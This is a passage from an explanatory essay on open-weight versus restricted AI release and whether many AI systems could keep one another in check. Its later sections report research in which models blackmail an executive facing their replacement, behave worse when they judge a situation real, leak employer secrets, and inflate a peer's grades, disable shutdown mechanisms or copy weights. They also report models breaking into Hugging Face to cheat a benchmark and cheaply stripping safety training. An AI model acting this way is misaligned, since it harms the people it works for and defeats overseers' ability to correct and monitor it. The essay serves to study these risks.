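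In either version, the fault arises while developers are building the system. Russell told an audience in New Delhi in February 2026 that building first and adding safety afterwards "just absolutely doesn't work", according to Mint. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) describes the approach he prefers, in which machines start out unsure what people want and learn it from how people behave.

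### Bostrom's button is a different objection

Bostrom told Wired in 2016 that if a button could do bad things to the world, you would not want to give it to everyone. His remark concerns misuse, because the button works exactly as it should and the danger is that somebody will want to press it. People nevertheless often quote him in support of the argument from design.

In his paper on openness, Bostrom gives a fuller version. Suppose it becomes cheap to engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains far too expensive. Someone will eventually release it, perhaps in a war, as part of a blackmail attempt or by accident. Release becomes more likely as more independent actors have the technology.

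If each of *n* holders independently has a chance *p* of pressing the button in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about one in 10,000 with a hundred holders and 63% with a million. With a billion holders, it is almost certain that someone will press the button, even though nearly all of them would be decent people. Howard's faith in the majority therefore does not answer this objection, but a good defence against the button would.

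If every holder were a saint, *p* would be close to zero, but a saint's AI could still pursue a mistaken objective.

Russell accepts both objections. In CNN's *The amazing and frightening potential of AI* (2023), he asks what would stop Dr. Evil from building a destructive AI even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one. More recently, in ERR's *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, he warned that within a year open-weight models might be so capable that releasing them would be like handing a weapon to billions of people, who could strip out the safeguards and get help with biological weapons. Since nobody can stop software from spreading, he wants manufacturers to build a permanent safety lock into the chips. He proposes this hardware restriction in addition to a better design.

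### What OpenAI's founders meant by "open"

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI lab DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces their email exchange, which comes from the court case between Musk and Altman.

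Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever replied within the hour. Sutskever restated Alexander's case without disputing it. He wrote that if there is a hard takeoff, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that it would make sense for the company to become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered the email with "Yup".

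After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted the email to show he had understood that its mission did not require open-sourcing artificial general intelligence. The quotation stops just before the remark about recruitment.

Other messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* also show the founders considering limits on openness. Three weeks before the launch, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 another founder, Greg Brockman, drafted answers for a fact-checker at Wired. He wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, and that OpenAI would always give away "all the benefits". He also repeated the argument from balance, that many agents of about equal ability could keep a bad actor in check, so the founders had not dropped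 it.

In private, at least some of the founders took "open" to mean widely shared benefits, and treated publishing research as a policy they could end. In Seger and colleagues' terms, they wanted to democratise the use of AI and perhaps its profits, but made no lasting promise about its development. The public heard something broader, because Altman had told Levy that any work OpenAI did would be available to everyone. The few emails and one-word reply show that people building OpenAI accepted Alexander's reasoning if his two assumptions held, but they cannot establish that anyone meant to mislead.

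### Keeping AI closed does not repair it

The four premises count equally against relying on secrecy. Keeping a system in one laboratory changes who holds it but not its design, so restriction alone cannot make AI safe either. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested inside a company that keeps most of its models closed. Restriction can provide time, but somebody has to use that time to work on the design. Alexander's preference for secrecy also depends on Dr. Good controlling the system, when it could just as well be Dr. Amoral.

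The premises also don't show that access is harmful. A flawed model that drafts letters may be a nuisance in a billion homes and still do far more good than harm. To conclude that access is dangerous, and not just insufficient for safety, Alexander has to assume the sudden jump, or Bostrom has to assume a button with no defence against it. Someone could accept all four premises and still favour wide release, because outside examiners might get flaws fixed sooner or because concentrated power seems worse.

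Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called it extremely unsafe in *Clopen AI* (2016) to release all the code for a human-level AI before thorough testing, but thought that releasing none would also be a mistake. Developers could publish the code that states the objective and withhold the code that pursues it. The public could then check whether the objective left out something people care about. This would suit the machines in Russell's original argument very well. It is harder with a language model, whose goals, if it has any, are spread through billions of learned numbers.

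Russell would require developers to show that a system meets safety requirements before they release it. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares AI to aeroplanes and medicines, which must meet such requirements before manufacturers can sell them. The rule would apply equally to a closed chatbot and to a model that anyone can download from Hugging Face.

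## Positions between open release and restriction

Most people in this debate stand somewhere between releasing everything and restricting everything. Russell's rule would still let a developer publish a model's weights once it had shown that the model was safe. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) comes close to the open extreme. It proposes a law that would make companies publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, but not of models they keep for their own use.

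In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten that August, Scott Alexander wrote that nobody had admitted to leading the campaign against open weights and that most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral.

### Testing by capability

Some supporters of open weights suspected Anthropic of wanting a ban. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not affect the people he worries about, since an authoritarian government can train a model in secret and give it directly to its army, and someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to be a legitimate American company.

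Amodei favors keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. He also wants mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether it shows signs of acting against people's intentions. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks people should use the tests to find out whether open models are more dangerous instead of deciding in advance.

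The same test would still be harder for open models to pass, because their developers cannot make up for a poor result with filters or customer checks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had written in June that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed", but the release of open weights cannot be reversed. Alexander adds that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Amodei's praise for harmless open models may soon apply to few of the strongest ones. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Amodei's colleague Guillaume Princen has already said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", which is hard to reconcile with judging each model by its test results.

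The proposal also assumes that people can predict a model's later behaviour by testing it. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* warns that testing is getting harder because models increasingly recognise when someone is studying them. With open models, people also retrain the model after testing and share versions that nobody has tested, a problem central to the case Toh and Jain (2026) make in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama model for less than $200. A useful test of an open model would therefore have to include a serious attempt to remove its safeguards.

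Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work and would have to include China. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. But so far even the White House's own voluntary testing framework, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described in August, explicitly excludes open models from its 30-day government review before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) pointed out that this leaves out the releases that worry Washington most, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies they might add open models.

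In November Amodei proposed a federal law that would have government agencies or licensed organisations test models and would let a regulator ban a release, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a law could stop Amazon from publishing its next model, but it could not stop Moonshot, which is based in China.

### Sorting models into tiers

Özcan and colleagues would make each model as open as the evidence of its safety allows. A pass-or-fail test can't accommodate a model that is safe enough for a university laboratory but not for everyone. Under their proposal, most models could stay freely downloadable. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers whose credentials the developer had checked could download it, much as UK Biobank does with health data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox,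 a closed environment, without receiving the weights.

They want common standards because one company's caution achieves little if a competitor releases something similar. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, had higher scores on combined benchmarks. (Those benchmarks measured general ability, so R1 may still have been less useful to someone making a weapon.)

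Toh and Jain would have regulators, rather than developers, run the tiers. Tier 1 would contain deliberately limited models for learning, which people could download anonymously. Tier 2 would serve research and business, with more identity checks and monitoring as the models get stronger. Tier 3 would contain the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use and whose weights nobody could download.

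A regulator would rate each model from 1 to 3 on its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the stakes in the field where people use it (*D*), and its purpose and safety record (*S*). The highest rating would decide the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

Suppose a small model for schools scores 1 on everything except autonomy, where it scores 3 because it can act for hours without human approval. It goes into tier 3. The rule stops a developer from avoiding controls by describing a powerful agent as a study aid, though it may also subject some harmless agents to those controls.

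Kimi K3.1 Pro would presumably belong in tier 3, but its weights are already public, and LLaMA's weights leaked despite vetting. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless of the rules. They claim only that tiers would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

Both proposals would give fewer people access to the strongest systems. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. Howard would see that as the concentration of power he warned about.

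### Opening some kinds of knowledge

Bostrom thinks that what developers should share depends on the kind of information. He thinks they should share their safety methods, provided that this does not reveal too much else. He also thinks they should be open about who governs them and what their goals are, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners on safety to beat it.

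He is less sure about revealing what a system can do. Early notice would help society prepare, but it could intensify the race. It would also show a government when to take over a leading project, which could be good or bad depending on the government.

Bostrom argues that the risk of publishing code and scientific results depends on how close advanced AI is. If it is still far off, publishing does little harm, because the work would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. Close to the final stage, publishing could deprive the leading developer of the chance to pause for safety work. Bostrom wrote before companies released the weights of large language models. By his reasoning, releasing a frontier model's weights late in the race could have the same effect, although weights help a rival less than a full recipe would.

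A developer following this advice has to separate safety methods from everything else, which is often difficult. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The developer also has to know when the late stage has begun. If Christiano is right that AI will greatly speed up AI research within a year or two, that stage may have already begun.

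Bostrom himself also objects that a laboratory's openness now does not commit it to staying open, so it may not prevent a monopoly, which is one of the main reasons to want openness. OpenAI's early openness, for example, did not oblige it to share its later models.

### Several accountable laboratories

Some safety work may also be dangerous to publish. Bengio (2023), a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, argues in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that methods for stopping a rogue AI should stay confidential, because a criminal or the AI itself could read them and plan around them. He disagrees with Bostrom less than it seems, because Bostrom mainly means methods for keeping one's own AI under control, while Bengio mainly means defences against somebody else's. Bengio also expects the researchers to share some of their safety methods with every country.

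He wants a group of democracies to fund a network of non-profit laboratories with a single mission: to build safe AI systems that can defend humanity against rogue ones. The laboratories would share their progress with one another but keep much of it from the rest of the world. They would be independent of governments, and their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and could pool their computing resources. If the work also produced something safe and useful, such as a medical application, universities or companies could develop it for everyone.

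Bengio shares Howard's worry that licensing could give a few laboratories dangerous power. He proposes several non-profit laboratories in different countries, so that if one democracy collapsed or one laboratory accidentally produced a rogue system, the others would still have comparable AI. He chose non-profits because AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, and investors would push a company to sell more.

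The laboratories would need AI at least as capable as any rogue system, but in 2026 private companies use their computing budgets to build the most capable systems. The laboratories would also have to keep secrets that companies and governments would pay heavily for. Bengio concedes that nobody knows how to build an AI guaranteed not to develop goals that conflict with people's. A defensive AI could therefore go rogue itself, and the other laboratories would have to stop it with systems built partly on the same shared research.

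Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, considers together the dangers of destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentrated power among strong ones, and loss of control. He wants the world to manage advanced AI as a global public good.

### Strengthening defences instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject most attempts to limit who has powerful AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call such limits "nonproliferation", the usual term for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it.

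The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* questions whether limits on AI would last. It explains that countries could enforce nuclear controls to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and openly available models are at most a few months behind the leading closed ones. To lengthen that delay, a government would have to restrict open weights, then access to closed services, then perhaps what researchers may publish. A single discovery that makes training cheaper could undo these restrictions, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

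To build resilience, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and experts can use AI to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do. Governments can also protect whistleblowers and build early-warning systems. Most of these measures would help whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or no AI at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that open models promote resilience if AI turns out to be a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would go ahead with open release cautiously and be ready to change course. They think a compromise between the two views of AI is unlikely to work, because measures that would contain a superintelligence tend to concentrate power, and measures that spread power could allow one to escape control. Still, they put most of their measures, though not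 wide release, in groups that they hope both camps can support, which is at least a partial compromise.

They expect dangerous faults to show up before anyone trusts a system with much. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its makers will switch it off and redesign it. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would be a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that AI also helps people to detect it. The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this does not show that it will continue to resemble earlier technologies. (Its author thinks their policy conclusions may be right anyway, because defenders must not fall behind.)

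Resilience is also difficult because governments have to pass new laws, provide money and get agencies to cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record on this. A small hospital may wait years for the budget to protect itself against misuse of a model that Moonshot can publish in an afternoon.

### Waiting for the first warning

Alexander, who argued against openness in 2015, is now neutral. He had assumed that anyone with the algorithms could run a frontier laboratory, before it became clear how much compute that takes. He still doubts that open weights will last, but he would rather wait and see than use up political goodwill on a ban. He also sees their appeal, because they could let people own their AI instead of depending on a corporation.

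On loss of control, he argues that large companies are currently as likely as hobbyists to produce a dangerous system, because nobody knows how to align AI. If the companies solve that problem, he expects them to have about six months with trustworthy AI before open models catch up, which they can use to warn people and prepare. His argument depends on the length of that lead. Raschka measured a gap of about two months when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, which would leave little time to prepare, although other measures give a longer gap.

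On misuse, Alexander argues that governments hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly once one has begun. He would therefore push for early action only where the first sign of trouble would come too late, as with an AI takeover, since a clever system would hide its plans until it was ready. He doesn't think hacking requires early action, because he expects criminals to do billions of dollars' worth of damage, after which everyone will panic and ban open weights.

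Biological attacks are the difficult case. Alexander is somewhat reassured by Wikipedia's list of such attacks by non-state groups, in which the median death toll is zero. He argues that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an attack with two victims would lead to a ban before there was one with thousands. He admits that attempts may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody attempts an attack between those two points.

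Suppose there is one serious attempt every five years on average, and over two years AI goes from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it by a thousand. If attempts come at random, there is about a 67% chance (e<sup>−0.4</sup>) of none in those two years, so the warning would probably not arrive in time. Alexander replies that AI will also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone will probably be enough to alarm governments. At one attempt a year, the chance of no warning falls to about 14%.

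Even a timely warning helps only if the truly dangerous model has not been released yet. A ban can stop only future releases, and China might not join it. Özcan and colleagues warn that society may discover it has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has released and misused the model. Alexander's plan works best if AI abilities grow in small steps and governments act between steps. He acknowledges that it means accepting some deaths and large losses, and he apologizes in case the world is destroyed.

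### What each position expects of design and distribution

None of these proposals relies on distribution alone to make an AI system do what people intend. The testing Amodei proposes would keep a badly designed model off the market but would not fix it. Alexander's proposal depends on someone else solving the control problem, preferably while closed models are ahead of open ones.

Another possibility is to make open models themselves safer. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Amodei mentions research by the companies Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make such models safer to release. If this work succeeded, wide access would be less dangerous.

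| Position | Expected of design | Expected of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by capability (Amodei) | Every sufficiently capable model passes safety tests | Open or closed, once a model has passed |
| Tiers (Özcan and colleagues; Toh and Jain) | Developers provide evidence of safety | Wide for weaker models, vetted users for the strongest |
| Selective openness (Bostrom) | The leading developer has time to finish its safety work, with outside help | Safety methods and goals public, code and science withheld late in the race |
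| Several laboratories (Bengio) | Public-interest laboratories build defensive AI that stays under control | Frontier AI shared within a network, safe applications for everyone |
| Resilience (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Developers find and fix faults during testing and ordinary use | Wide for now, with readiness to change course |
| Wait and react (Alexander) | Closed developers solve the control problem while they lead | Open until a first disaster leads to restrictions |

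## Would many AI systems keep one another in check?

Some supporters of wide access argue that a balance among AI systems would give some protection against loss of control, without anyone's AI having to be fixed first. Suppose many developers have AI of roughly equal ability, and one of their systems fails and starts copying itself onto other people's computers. It would then face many equally capable systems that still do what the people running them want, and those people would want it stopped.

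When OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the staff there contained them with the help of another company's model. That is encouraging, but OpenAI's models were only trying to cheat on a benchmark. A system that was trying to avoid being stopped would be harder to contain, especially if the defenders' model had the same fault.

The argument holds more generally only if the other systems haven't failed in the same way and they act against the one that failed instead of helping it.

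### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom calls this argument "quite problematic" in his paper on openness. One of his objections is that AI systems could hold one another back without helping people. He points out that modern humans have always competed with one another, and that this did little for the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. Competition may stop any one AI system from taking everything, but it doesn't give the systems a reason to look after people.

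Systems can also fail through their interactions. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales. Those programs were very simple compared with today's AI. Bostrom expects advanced systems to have new ways of failing together, partly because they may be able to coordinate by means that people lack. More systems also mean more possible interactions, since ten systems form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500.

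Even a working balance might not last, because one AI or a coalition could make a technological breakthrough that the rest could not match. Wide access gives limited protection against this. The best downloadable models are months behind the closed ones, and a few months could matter a great deal if AI starts to speed up AI research.

Bostrom's remaining objection is that the systems may be too alike. If they are copies or slight modifications of one template, they may all contain the same control flaw. Openness makes this more likely, because laboratories can reuse one another's code instead of inventing their own. But openness probably also leads to more developers, so Bostrom could not say whether it would make the world's AI more or less diverse. He adds that if having many AIs did help, it might be better for one developer to build them all and keep them evenly matched, although those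 systems would probably be even more alike.

### How much a shared flaw matters

Engineers call it a correlated failure when several systems fail together because they share a flaw. Even a small chance of a correlated failure removes most of the added safety of having many systems.

Suppose ten AI systems each have a 10% chance of failing, independently of one another. The chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now add a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all fail. The chance that all fail is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ, where *c* is the chance of the shared flaw, *p* is each system's chance of failing without it, and *n* is the number of systems.

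| Number of systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% chance of a common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

Going from one system to three helps a lot in either case. After that, adding systems barely helps if they may share a flaw, because even a hundred of them would still all fail together about 5% of the time.

The example favors the argument from balance because it counts the group as safe if even one system works. If it took six working systems out of ten to contain the others, independent failures would defeat the group about once in 600 cases. The common flaw would still defeat it about 5% of the time, so it would remain by far the larger danger.

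A million people running identical copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore add very little protection, at least against flaws in the model itself. Ten models with very different designs would add much more. The 5% is invented, though, and nobody knows the true figure for advanced AI. Researchers have instead measured how often different models make the same mistakes, which is easier.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

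In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. One of their datasets covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Models choosing among those options at random would have matched a third of the time, but these models matched 60% of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

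Using models from different companies reduced shared errors surprisingly little. In the first dataset, after Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy, two models from the same company matched on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy made a bigger difference. If one model in a pair was a standard deviation more accurate, the pair matched over 5 points more often. This weakens the argument from balance, which relies on the most capable systems to restrain one another.

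Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and twenty human recruiters might all have rejected them too.

The same trend appears in a study of 130 models by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers used a measure that removes this effect:

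κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more often than independent models with the same accuracy would. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of ten-option questions would agree on about 81% of them. If two models with that accuracy agreed on 90.5%, κ would be about 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, and found that κ rose with accuracy.

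The researchers then had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a Meta model's 67%. But the smaller Qwen model had scored lower than the Meta model on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 41% against 51%.

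This makes it harder for laboratories to check one another's models in the way Naam hopes. A rival's model may still catch many mistakes, but it is likely to miss those it would make itself.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority sometimes outvoted it. People trying to contain a dangerous AI could have a similar problem if one system warned them and fourteen others reported no danger.

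These studies use artificial tasks, mostly exam questions, and picking the wrong article of a legal code is a different kind of failure from going out of control. Some wrong answers also look more plausible than others, so both people and models choose them more often. The results therefore give good reason to doubt that different companies' systems fail independently, but they don't measure how often those systems would go out of control together.

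### Different companies, similar misbehaviour

Tests of harmful behaviour come closer to that. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) reports blackmail tests, like those Russell cites, on 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model handled email for a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with a system with different priorities, and that he was having an affair. Twelve of the 16 models blackmailed him in more than half of their 100 runs. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

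Anthropic had adjusted the scenario until it worked on two of its own Claude models, so it did not expect such high rates from other companies' models. But the rates varied widely between models. GPT-4o blackmailed the executive in 15% of runs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did, though its rate rose to 12% after a small change to the prompt. When Anthropic removed the conflicting goal and left only the threat of replacement, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero, while Opus 4's fell only from 96% to 86%. Given this variety, a group of these models would probably include some that could raise the alarm. These tests don't show whether they would, because Anthropic tested each model alone and gave none of them the job of watching another.

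Anthropic contrived the setting to close off the honest options, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. When it removed both the threat and the conflicting goal, no model blackmailed anyone, and in 2025 the company knew of no such case in real use. But the artificial setting may also have hidden some bad behaviour. When Anthropic told Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model used blackmail in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was, and in 55% of those where it concluded that the situation was real.

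Newer Claude models do much better on these tests. The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that Anthropic said every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score. Anthropic found that it could reduce the rate to zero by training a model on a small set of conversations in which the model advises someone about an ethical dilemma. So at least one developer can largely remove this fault, which should make it less likely that every company's models share it.

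A model that scores well on a test can still behave badly elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial temptations, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training. In a summer 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described new failures in simulated workplaces, including an agent that altered records and another that hid a code change. If every company trains its models to pass the same published tests, the models may all share the faults those tests miss.

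Faults may also pass from one model to another, since developers often train models on other models' outputs. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, which showed no visible sign of the obsession, and the second model sometimes became fond of cats too. The trait passed between models built from the same base model, and many open-weight models are variants of a few popular ones.

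The fondness for cats was harmless, and the researchers had planted it on purpose. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also disputes how general the effect is, attributing it to LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone. If that is right, the danger is narrower than it first seemed, but it would remain, because many people with a downloaded model can afford only cheap fine-tuning.

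### Would one AI report another?

Even if the systems have different flaws, they can keep one another in check only if one acts against another instead of helping it. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues that people can arrange this even with systems they don't trust.

He would divide a large task among many AI systems. Some would compete to propose plans and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and other systems would monitor the results. If one system proposed a deceptive plan, a single honest critic could expose it. If ten critics each had an independent 30% chance of reporting the deception, the chance that at least one would report it would be 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the critics were identical copies that always acted alike, the chance would still be 30%.

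According to Drexler, collusion is easier among a few similar AI systems that can communicate freely, interact repeatedly and observe one another. Using many different systems that communicate only through narrow channels and keep no memory between tasks makes it harder. He thinks developers would often want this arrangement anyway, because varied critics also produce better answers.

The usual objection is that systems much cleverer than people could find a way to cooperate that their operators had not foreseen. They might not need to exchange messages if each could predict what the others would do. Drexler thinks it is a mistake to assume that collusion is inevitable, and he is right that nobody has shown that it is. But nobody has tested his arrangement on systems that clever. The arrangement also seems much safer with many critics than with two, since two systems need to win over only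 each other.

Current models are already less reliable as critics than Drexler's plan requires. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes an experiment in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models from American and Chinese developers jobs at a fictional company, such as grading another AI system's work or managing the server that held its weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other system's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, yet all seven tried to at significant rates. Some inflated the other system's marks, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to another server. In trials where the records showed that Gemini 3 Flash had worked well with the other system, it disabled the mechanism 99.7% of the time.

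The models protected even systems that had been uncooperative, though less often. The presence of another AI also made some of them harder to switch off. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when alone and in 31% when another system was present. In that experiment, adding a second system made the first less safe, the opposite of what should happen if AI systems keep one another in check.

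Unlike the others, Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the work and argued that the other system deserved an appeal. Anthropic counts it among the models with a perfect score in the blackmail tests, so a good result there did not make it a dependable inspector. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a secret one, because people can see it and give the job to someone else.

It isn't clear how far these results apply outside the laboratory. In March 2026, Google DeepMind found that models in earlier experiments had resisted shutdown largely because their prompts stressed how important their goals were. Without such language, which companies rarely use, the behaviour almost vanished. Dawn Song, who led the Californian research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also saw Gemini 3.1 Pro copy weights when it ran inside software that companies use to build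 agents, although the scenario was still fictional. The researchers do not know why the models do this. The models may be role-playing, or safety training may have taught them too broad an idea of harm.

Drexler's plan may survive these results, because an operator can hide from the critics whose work they are judging and what will happen if the marks are low. Wide release gives nobody that power. Once millions of people run their own agents on the internet, the conditions look quite different:

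| Condition that makes collusion harder | In a system that one operator designs | Among widely released systems |
|---|---|---|
| Many participants | The operator can add more | Yes |
| Different histories and goals | The operator can choose varied models | Partly, as many share a base model |
| Narrow channels of communication | The operator can enforce them | No |
| No memory of past dealings | The operator can reset the systems | Rarely |
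| One honest system can spoil the scheme | Yes, if people act on its report | Only if others can still stop the rest |

The last condition matters most for containment. Hiding a bad plan requires every critic to keep quiet, but seizing computers may require only a few systems to cooperate. Drexler's argument therefore supports careful design much more than it supports giving everyone access. Both a company that kept its models closed and a hospital that downloaded several open ones could follow his advice.

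### What a lasting balance would need

Bostrom describes a world in which openness would help with the control problem. In that world, no AI system would be strong enough to seize control, alone or in a coalition. The systems would compete for customers and investors by offering good deals, much as companies do. They could share a design as long as they had different goals. Separate developers would naturally give them different goals. A single developer would have less reason to, because an AI with some other goal would not be working entirely in that developer's interest.

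An Anthropic experiment suggests how well AI systems with different goals might check one another. The company tested Claude Opus 4 with eight goals, in four pairs of opposites, and let it leak its employer's secrets to a rival that shared its goal. The model sometimes leaked them whichever goal it had, from 2% of runs when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was to promote individual autonomy. Two copies with opposite goals would therefore both sometimes leak secrets, but to opposite sides. They might well get in each other's way, as Bostrom's imagined world requires, but the employer would still lose its secrets, possibly to both rivals.

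Companies compete for customers partly because the law stops them from robbing people. Bostrom doubts that a balance among AI systems would last long, or that people would do well under it, without a state strong enough to regulate the systems and keep order. Such a state would presumably need very capable AI of its own, so the balance would still depend on somebody holding a great deal of power.

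Bostrom suggests that without such a state, the world might look more like seventeenth-century Europe. The AI systems would be the great powers, and human populations would be like the small principalities that tried to stay safe by allying with whichever side looked likely to win.

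## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

Even if AI systems did exactly what their users wanted, some users would use them to attack people. Wide access would give better tools to both these attackers and the people they target. The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. The companies behind the July 2026 letter on open weights expect defenders to gain more. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's reply that it seemed at least as likely to him that attackers would.

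### Why software and biology differ

Email spam shows how defenders can do well even when attackers never give up. A spammer can send a million messages for almost nothing. But one filter protects a huge number of inboxes, its makers can update it within hours, and a message that slips through usually does little harm. Spam would be much more dangerous if every inbox had to be protected separately, if updating the filter took years, or if one missed message could cause harm that spread widely.

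Much of computer security resembles defense against spam. A company that repairs a flaw in its software can send the repair to every customer at almost no cost per copy. After a break-in, the victim can usually change its passwords and restore its files from a backup. But an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people before anyone restores the systems.

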